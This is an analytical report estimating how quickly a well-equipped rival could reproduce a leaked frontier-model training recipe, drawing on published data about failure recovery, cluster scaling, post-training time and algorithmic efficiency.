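ByteRobust saves a checkpoint after every training step, so a failure means repeating about one step of work. It keeps the checkpoint in the servers' main memory and copies it to other machines when training isn't using the network. Each copy goes to a machine outside the original machine's parallel groups, so it remains available if ByteRobust removes a whole group. On 16,384 GPUs, each save paused training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a standard method, and checkpointing slowed training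 by less than 1% overall.

With these methods, ByteDance's three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) reports 98.48% availability for a run of less than 30 days on tens of thousands of accelerators. Availability may not count repeated work as lost time, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Less experienced teams can lose much more time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a run on 504 Nvidia B200s in which software automatically restarted the job after failures. Only a third of the 12 series of automatic restart attempts succeeded, though that was 2.7 times the success rate of manual recovery. The median downtime with automatic retries was 1.9 hours. If every failure took that long, 580 failures would stop a run for 46 days.

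*SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures, reports that finding the fault becomes the slowest part of recovery once checkpoints are frequent and quick to load. Meta's engineers built a tool that finds faults by analysing messages between GPUs, which takes less than five seconds even on 32,000 GPUs. They tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in jobs on hundreds of GPUs. It identified the faulty machine in 97.8% of cases and gave a short list of candidates in the rest.

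A memory error or a brief network fault can crash the training process but leave the GPU usable, so some failures don't require new hardware. Restarting on the same machines solved 23% of failures in ByteDance's largest jobs and 73% in a study on 256 GPUs that Kim and colleagues cite. Their system, Leto, keeps the model in GPU memory when the training process crashes and has a second process ready to take over. Without Leto, recovery on 64 A100s took 88 seconds even with spare machines and checkpoints in memory, including 53 seconds of repeated work. Across their tests, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best alternatives.

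Reconnecting 98,000 GPUs takes about 200 seconds, so 580 failures would add up to 32 hours of reconnecting alone over the run. At 88 seconds per failure the total would be 14 hours, but the 88-second figure comes from a very small cluster. A developer who restarts every GPU after every failure would therefore lose more than a day unless the software can be made to reconnect faster.

### Training on without the failed GPUs

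The alternative is to let the healthy replicas carry on, using a slightly smaller batch until the missing one returns.

Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in different data centres, and hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Google kept training during repairs, at about 97% of full speed. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), each interruption therefore lasted tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more. Overall, the TPUs spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the lost time came from these short interruptions, and the other half from rare cases in which this method failed.

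*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares this 93% with 97% for the first Gemini model, which Google trained at a smaller scale. Google reached 97%, up from 85%, by keeping extra copies of the model's state in memory, so that the run could recover quickly from an intact copy after a failure (*Gemini*, 2023). Google also keeps spare hardware ready, and its optical switches can replace a broken block of 64 chips with any other. In the newest system, Ironwood, four jobs of 2,048 chips each leave 16 spare blocks, about 11% of the machine.

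Salpekar and colleagues tested a similar method on Meta's 98,000-GPU cluster, using 12 replicas of the model. When a GPU fails, its replica restarts while the other 11 keep training. To rejoin, the restarted replica copies the current state from a healthy one during a training step and contributes a gradient of zero at the end of that step, so all 12 have the same weights after the update.

Salpekar and colleagues calculate the new method's benefit assuming a failure every 18 minutes. If all GPUs stop for 10 of those minutes, 44% of the time is left for training. With the new method, they count three minutes with all GPUs stopped, seven with 11 of the 12 replicas training and eight with all 12 training, which amounts to 80% of the training possible without failures.

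The three-minute figure is slightly too low. In the actual test, all training stopped for about three minutes when the replica failed and for about 100 seconds more when it rejoined, nearly five minutes in total. With that total, the same calculation gives about 71%. A device that smooths power consumption and a software bug caused 90 seconds of the delay. The engineers had found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test.

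Training with a changing number of replicas didn't seem to harm the model. In tests on 256 GPUs, Meta's engineers trained models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens and removed up to three replicas at a time, sometimes for thousands of steps. The loss fluctuated more for a while but ended at the same level as it would have without failures.

The method would need changes for a run of a few days. Meta's steps took about 20 seconds, long enough for a returning replica to copy the model within one step. With steps of half a second, the healthy replicas would either have to wait or get many steps ahead. Meta's 60-second timeout for detecting failures would also be too long, since 580 such waits add up to almost ten hours.

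Another approach is to have several groups of GPUs process the same data, so that the gradient is complete even when some of them fail. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) arranges this redundancy so that it requires two to three times the normal computation, regardless of how many failures it has to cover. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, training took 40% to 50% less time than with traditional replication. Doubling the computation makes sense only if restarts would otherwise take up most of the run.

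### Loss spikes and silent errors

Some problems can ruin the training without stopping the run. In a loss spike, for example, the model's loss suddenly jumps. If the loss doesn't recover by itself, the developers have to return to a checkpoint from before the spike and either change the settings or skip the data that seems to have caused it. Meta saw few spikes while training Llama 3 405B and never had to intervene. In the Gemini 2.5 run, about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks to fix problems with the model.

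Repeated steps slow a short run less than restarts do, because the repeated steps get faster along with all the others. Repeating 4.5% of the steps would add about five hours to 4.4 days of computing. The time people need to work out what went wrong doesn't shrink when the steps get faster.

The cause may also be silent data corruption, in which a chip occasionally calculates wrongly without reporting an error. The all-reduce then spreads the wrong number to every replica. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) links errors deliberately introduced into pretraining to jumps in the loss and to NaN ("not a number") values, which make further training impossible. Frequent checkpoints don't help if the error goes unnoticed for hours, because the newest checkpoints are corrupted too.

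A faulty chip is hard to find because it works correctly most of the time. Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults at ByteDance. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors on just seven machines caused 37 interruptions, and some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

ByteDance narrows down the search for a faulty machine by rerunning part of the job on small groups of machines. With 24 machines, for example, it first tests six groups of four neighbours, then regroups them so that each new group shares at most one machine with any old one. The faulty machine is the one in both failing groups. Even with such methods, ByteDance took 71 minutes on average to resolve a case of NaN values. Llama 3 had six recorded silent corruptions in 54 days, which implies about seven over the whole run.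 At 71 minutes each, they would stop training for about nine hours, almost as long as 580 one-minute restarts.

Google has reduced this delay by making its calculations exactly repeatable. When a step looked suspicious during the Gemini 2.5 run, the software immediately reran it and compared the intermediate results from each chip. It reran about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those reruns revealed a real hardware error. Google usually identified the faulty chip within a few minutes, which could take many hours on earlier large runs. Ironwood chips also repeat randomly chosen calculations when idle and compare the results. Jouppi and colleagues say this has exposed defective chips that every other test had missed.

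## How fast a rival with ample hardware could repeat a run

A developer with 131,072 H100s and everything else it needed could probably repeat Llama 3 405B's pretraining in two to three weeks. With 250,000 H100s it might take nine days, but only if the cluster recovered from each failure in about a minute.

These estimates assume that the rival already has the recipe (the model design, the training settings, and the mix and order of the data), the data itself, software that works on a cluster of this size, and accelerators that are installed and connected. They also assume that it runs no experiments of its own and starts training on the first day.

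### Llama 3 405B on larger clusters

At the 400 TFLOP/s per GPU that Meta achieved, the computation would take 67 days on 16,384 H100s and 4.4 days on 250,000. In practice, GPUs slow down as each one's share of a step shrinks. Meta's GPUs ran 7% slower when their number doubled, so the estimate below applies the same loss to each doubling up to 65,536 GPUs. Beyond that it uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cube-root rule, under which each doubling slows each GPU by 21%. Their formula for the largest efficient cluster puts the start of this steeper decline at 100,000 to 250,000 GPUs, but it assumes a nearly perfect network, so an earlier start seems safer. GPUs on the three larger clusters then run at 86%, 69% and 55% of Meta's speed.

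The estimate also assumes one failure per 45,600 GPU-hours, as in Meta's run, and includes failures that happen during a restart and force it to begin again. Saving checkpoints takes almost no time.

| H100s | Computing at Meta's speed per GPU | Computing with slower GPUs | Total, 1-minute restarts | Total, 10-minute restarts | What limits the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 67 days | 67 days | 67 days | 71 days | Number of GPUs |
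| 65,536 | 17 days | 19 days | 20 days | 25 days | Number of GPUs |
| 131,072 | 8.4 days | 12 days | 13 days | 20 days | Communication, or restarts if they are slow |
| 250,000 | 4.4 days | 7.9 days | 8.7 days | 20 days | Communication, or restarts if they are slow |

If restarts take ten minutes, going from 131,072 to 250,000 GPUs does not shorten the run. The larger cluster fails every 11 minutes on average, so another failure often interrupts a restart, and the average recovery takes 16 minutes. About 1,050 failures stop the run for a total of 12 days. Ten-minute restarts are realistic, since Meta's restarts on about 98,000 GPUs took up to that long. Much shorter ones are realistic too, since most interruptions of Google's Gemini 2.5 run lasted tens of seconds.

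The slowdown is the least certain part of the estimate, because even 65,536 GPUs would need a different layout from Meta's. Fixed delays matter much less, because the average step on 250,000 GPUs takes about 0.6 seconds, roughly twelve times the most realistic minimum for H100s.

The table's totals are probably slightly low. The GPU-hours from Meta's actual run come to 78 days on 16,384 GPUs, about 10% more than the table's 71 days.

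A rival could also use larger batches, though it would then no longer be repeating the run exactly. With 64 million tokens per step, each of 250,000 GPUs would have about as much work per step as each of 62,500 GPUs has with Meta's batches, so each would run faster. But the model would need about 20.6 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, so the computing time would fall only from 7.9 days to 6.7. At 135 million tokens per step, the extra data outweighs the gain in speed, and the computing takes 8.4 days. Larger batches and finer division of each step therefore reduce the gain from each other, and combining them still leaves a run of about a week.

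### A frontier run of 2026

Llama 3 405B is now an old model, and the leading developers mostly keep the size of their runs secret. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that outsiders generally overestimate these figures.

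Anthropic's total covers post-training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Nesov considers the case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

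Cluster sizes are just as uncertain. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online commentary, puts the pretraining clusters of 2024 at about 100,000 H100s and guesses that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were sized for them. Meta's largest published test was close to that size, and each H100 in it sustained about 450 TFLOP/s. The table below uses that speed for 100,000 H100s and applies the cube-root rule to scale from there to 250,000. For Nvidia's newer GB300, it uses about 1,400 TFLOP/s, the speed implied by the company's DeepSeek-V3 benchmark. Each range covers restarts of one to ten minutes, with the same failure rate as before.

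| Size of run | 100,000 H100s | 250,000 H100s | 100,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 27–37 days | 15–35 days | 9–12 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Nesov's case for Fable 5) | 80–111 days | 46–104 days | 26–36 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 133–185 days | 77–174 days | 43–59 days |

A rival with 100,000 H100s could therefore repeat most of the 2026 Claude models in about a month, and one with as many GB300s might need less than two weeks. The GB300 figures are optimistic because they come from a short test of a much smaller model. Frontier models are also probably sparse, which tends to make them use chips less efficiently. But the totals for Claude include reinforcement learning, so pretraining alone would take less time.

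The size of the run affects the duration more than anything else in the table. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but it labels the estimate speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Across that range alone, the duration varies by a factor of four.

### Repeating OLMo 3 7B from a published recipe

Google engineers have tried something close to this on a much smaller model. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how they retrained the Allen Institute's 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model from scratch. They used TPUs and Google's own training software, MaxText, whereas the institute had used GPUs and PyTorch, a common programming library.

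The Google team had better conditions than a rival with a leaked recipe could expect. The institute had published its data, code, settings, checkpoints, logs and test results, and its staff took part in the work. The team could compare its run with the original at every stage.

They began with the institute's untrained weights, converted to the new software. Before training, they checked the conversion by feeding the same text to both versions of the model. On sequences of 8,192 tokens, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token 98.75% of the time, and the remaining differences were small enough to come from rounding.

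The new run then followed the published loss curve through 5.93 trillion tokens and 1.41 million steps and ended at the same loss. It also matched the original on held-out text, even though the team replaced two joined learning-rate schedules with a single one and used the publicly released version of the data mix. In a separate test, the team started from different random weights, and the training loss stayed close to the original for 50,000 steps, or 3.5% of the full run.

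The run took several weeks, and three things went wrong:

- A bug in the software that feeds text to the model made the new run look better than the original. Tests on held-out text revealed that the model was memorising its training data.
- A machine failed during the second stage, which trains on selected data. The team resumed from a checkpoint and repeated 127 steps, and the loss at each one was identical to the first time.
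- After about 1.05 million steps of the main stage, the team lost three quarters of its chips. It kept the batch size the same and continued on the rest, with almost no change in speed per chip.

The bug was the most dangerous of the three because it made the run look successful. A rival that watched only the training loss could have finished the run before finding out that its model was worse. Losing chips probably added the most time. If they never came back, the last quarter of the steps took longer than the first three quarters.

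Amirkhanyan and colleagues also spent time making the software faster. On Ironwood, Google's newest TPU, they reached 44.5% utilisation, and they estimate that the improvements saved roughly a third of the compute budget. Without them, the run would have taken about 50% longer on the same chips. A rival moving to a different type of chip would have to either do this work first or accept a slower run.

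The experiment is good evidence that a complete recipe works on different hardware, but much weaker evidence about speed on a large cluster, because the run needed only about 1/150 of Llama 3 405B's arithmetic. The team had also not yet run the long-context stage or the post-training.

### Different sites, chips and number formats

The estimates assume that all the chips are on one fast network, but a rival's 250,000 accelerators might be split across five sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centres, so distance doesn't rule out a large run, but the links between sites have to carry the gradients at every step. Methods like DiLoCo instead send data between sites far less often. Tools for this are becoming easier to get, and in August 2026 MaxText added support for Streaming DiLoCo, a version that synchronises the model one part at a time. But using it changes the training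 recipe, and the published tests of its effect on the loss used models of at most 10 billion parameters.

Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers can speed up the run. In Google's *Inside the optimization of FP8 training on Ironwood*, a DeepSeek-V3 model on 256 TPUs processed 3,307 tokens per second per chip with 8-bit numbers and 2,590 with 16-bit, making the 8-bit run about 1.3 times as fast. Its loss stayed close to that of the 16-bit run. The same speedup would shorten 12 days of computing to a little over nine. The speedup would probably be smaller on a cluster limited by communication, although 8-bit numbers can also reduce the data the chips exchange.

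A different batch size may force the rival to retune the learning rate and perhaps change the optimiser. Developers can sometimes complete a run despite large changes partway through. Marin, an open project that publishes its training as it happens, moved its 8-billion-parameter model to a different type of TPU after 2.7 trillion tokens. It increased the batch size by 50% to make better use of the new chips and also changed the learning-rate schedule. These changes helped Marin finish a small model, but that doesn't show the model was as good as it would have been without them.

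A rival with a proven recipe avoids many dead ends but can still make its own mistakes. In Marin's next, larger run, the developers had to repeat the final learning-rate decay because of contaminated data and poor shuffling (Google, *Training Marin 32B*, 2025). If a decay covers the last tenth of a 13-day run, repeating it adds little more than a day, plus the time needed to find the problem. A fault that affects the whole run and goes unnoticed until the end doubles the duration.

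Larger teams with better tests will make fewer mistakes, but will probably still make some. A sensible rival would first do a short rehearsal on the full cluster, which might add several days to the schedule but save several weeks.

### The stages after pretraining

Near the end of pretraining, developers lower the learning rate to or near zero, often while switching to better data. Long-context training comes next, followed by post-training, which increasingly relies on reinforcement learning.

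More hardware speeds up learning-rate decay and long-context training much as it does the rest of pretraining. Olmo 3 32B's main stage took 44.5 days, and the later stages on selected data and long texts took less than three days. Llama 3's long-context phase used about 800 billion tokens, around 5% of the model's data. At the reduced speed assumed above, 131,072 GPUs would process that many tokens in less than a day, though attention takes more arithmetic on long sequences.

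In reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, the model writes answers to a set of problems, software scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. The model writes one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through all its layers. More chips let it write more answers at once, but they soon stop making each answer faster to write.

A model that writes 100 tokens per second takes five minutes to write a 30,000-token answer, however many other answers the cluster is producing. If each update has to wait for a complete set of such answers, a thousand updates take at least 3.5 days. Tasks that require the model to run programs or use a computer can take much longer. Developers reduce the waiting by starting new answers before the latest update is ready, so some answers come from slightly older weights. Training can become unstable if those weights are too old.

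Published durations for post-training are similar to those for pretraining, although post-training uses far less hardware. According to *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute extended the reinforcement learning for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by 21 days on 224 GPUs. The extension took about half as many days as the main pretraining stage but used only 12% as many GPU-hours. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam took four weeks, and post-training for the small EngGPT2 model took about ten days.

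A shorter job on a much larger model suggests that good hardware speeds up training. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes training the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 as a coding agent. K3 completed 50 steps within a day and matched the performance that a model about a tenth its size had reached in several days. At that pace, 1,000 steps would take up to 20 days. The comparison comes from a company that sells such training, and it covers a single task.

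Feng and Bertoncini also describe a delay from saving checkpoints. A full checkpoint of K3 is about 28 terabytes, and their shared storage accepted 5 to 6 gigabytes per second, so saving one would have taken 75 to 90 minutes. They made this 2.2 to 4.4 times as fast by skipping a temporary copy in each machine's memory, but a save still takes about 17 to 41 minutes. At the failure rate of Meta's run, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 27 minutes, so a large pretraining run would have to keep its frequent checkpoints in memory, as ByteDance does.

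A rival in a hurry could probably finish post-training in one to four weeks. The low end assumes that it can generate far more answers at once than these developers did, and that it would then need fewer updates. The published runs don't show how well that works. If it doesn't, post-training could take longer than pretraining on the largest clusters.

### What a more efficient recipe changes

The estimates so far all assume a fixed amount of arithmetic, but a better recipe can reach the same loss with much less. Magic, a company that develops coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP, using roughly $500,000 of computing on GB200s. A run ten times as large, costing about $4 million, predicted held-out text better than any open base model.

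This is Magic's own result, on tests it designed. To limit the risk of testing on training data, the company used private code, new mathematics problems and recent research papers with few citations. The saving depended heavily on the test. Compared with V4 Pro, it was 48-fold on private code, 127-fold on reasoning about mathematics problems and 21-fold on mathematics papers. Magic also gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sports, where its advantage may be much smaller. The tests measured how well the models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how useful they would be after post-training.

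Digital Applied lists V4 Pro at 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At Meta's speed, that run would take 274 days on 1,024 H100s, a cluster the size of the Allen Institute's. A run with a fiftieth of the arithmetic would take five and a half days on the same cluster.

Greater efficiency shortens a run much less for a rival that already has plenty of chips. If a 50-fold saving in compute comes equally from a smaller model and less data, each shrinks about sevenfold. The critical batch size grows with the amount of data, so a run with a seventh of the data also has to use smaller batches. By the law that Zhang and colleagues fitted, the number of steps falls only by a factor of 2.8. A smaller model usually has fewer layers too, which shortens the minimum time per step by a factor of about 1.7. The minimum duration therefore falls only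 about fivefold, and the efficiency mostly reduces the number of chips the rival needs.

A 50-fold saving may not hold in a frontier run. The largest run Magic plots used about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the limit that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements have little effect in small runs but help more as compute grows. But Magic also found that many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones. Magic's saving is also measured against open models. Leading closed developers may already use some of the same methods, so a rival can't multiply Magic's saving by theirs.

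Magic attributes its result to "tens of changes" in the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, whose effects multiply. If 30 equal changes produced a 50-fold saving, each would save only about 12% of the arithmetic. A rival that learned half of them would get a sevenfold saving, so even a partial leak could be very valuable if those changes work without the others. Magic took a long time to find the changes, and its first attempts to train larger models kept breaking down until it fixed the bugs and made training stable.

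### How long a lead lasts after a leak

A leaked recipe saves a rival the experiments that led to it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas explains that a developer wants to be sure its methods are right before it commits to a long and expensive pretraining run. The article gives Grok 4 as a possible example of a run without the best methods. xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model at the time, but it wasn't much better in assessments than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. A developer with plenty of chips but a weaker recipe would gain the most from a leak.

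Anthropic treats such information as valuable. When the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

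For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimates above give 9 to 37 days of pretraining on 100,000 chips and one to four weeks of post-training. A fully prepared rival would therefore be **about two to nine weeks** behind. Moving the software to new chips, or one serious mistake, could easily add another month. The largest runs would take longer. One the size of Grok 4's could take up to about seven months on 100,000 H100s with slow restarts.

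The leader would keep improving its methods in the meantime. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, those methods would become about 20% more efficient in nine weeks. At sixfold, the top of Epoch's range, the gain would be about 36%. Both gains are small compared with the differences in chips between developers. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, which would make a stolen recipe go out of date sooner.

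The two to nine weeks apply if the rival gets the recipe on the day the leader finishes its model. An earlier leak would shorten the gap, because the leader also has to go through pretraining and post-training. In its work on research spending, Epoch AI assumes that developers use a model's computing budget several months before its release. A rival that got the recipe just as the leader began its final run could finish at about the same time, or earlier if it had more chips.

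Commenters have also debated what Anthropic's compute figure means for international agreements. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal under which developers would have to publish their algorithmic advances while a monitoring system watched every cluster large enough to use them. The plan relies on unmonitored clusters being too small. backslashN argues that if frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller clusters could become dangerous sooner than the plan allows for. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan's creators thought, so a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that a model at the level of Fable 5 might take 10²⁶ FLOP even with the newest methods.

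None of the three estimates how long a covert run would take, but the compute formula gives a rough estimate. At Meta's speed per GPU, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about eight years on 1,000 H100s, nearly ten months on 10,000 and about a month on 100,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s is therefore no threat at this level unless the training recipe becomes far more efficient. A cluster of 10,000 is closer to being one, because its run would be only slightly longer than the longest worth starting by Epoch's estimate. Another threefold improvement in algorithms would cut the time to just over three months, the usual length of a frontier run in 2024.
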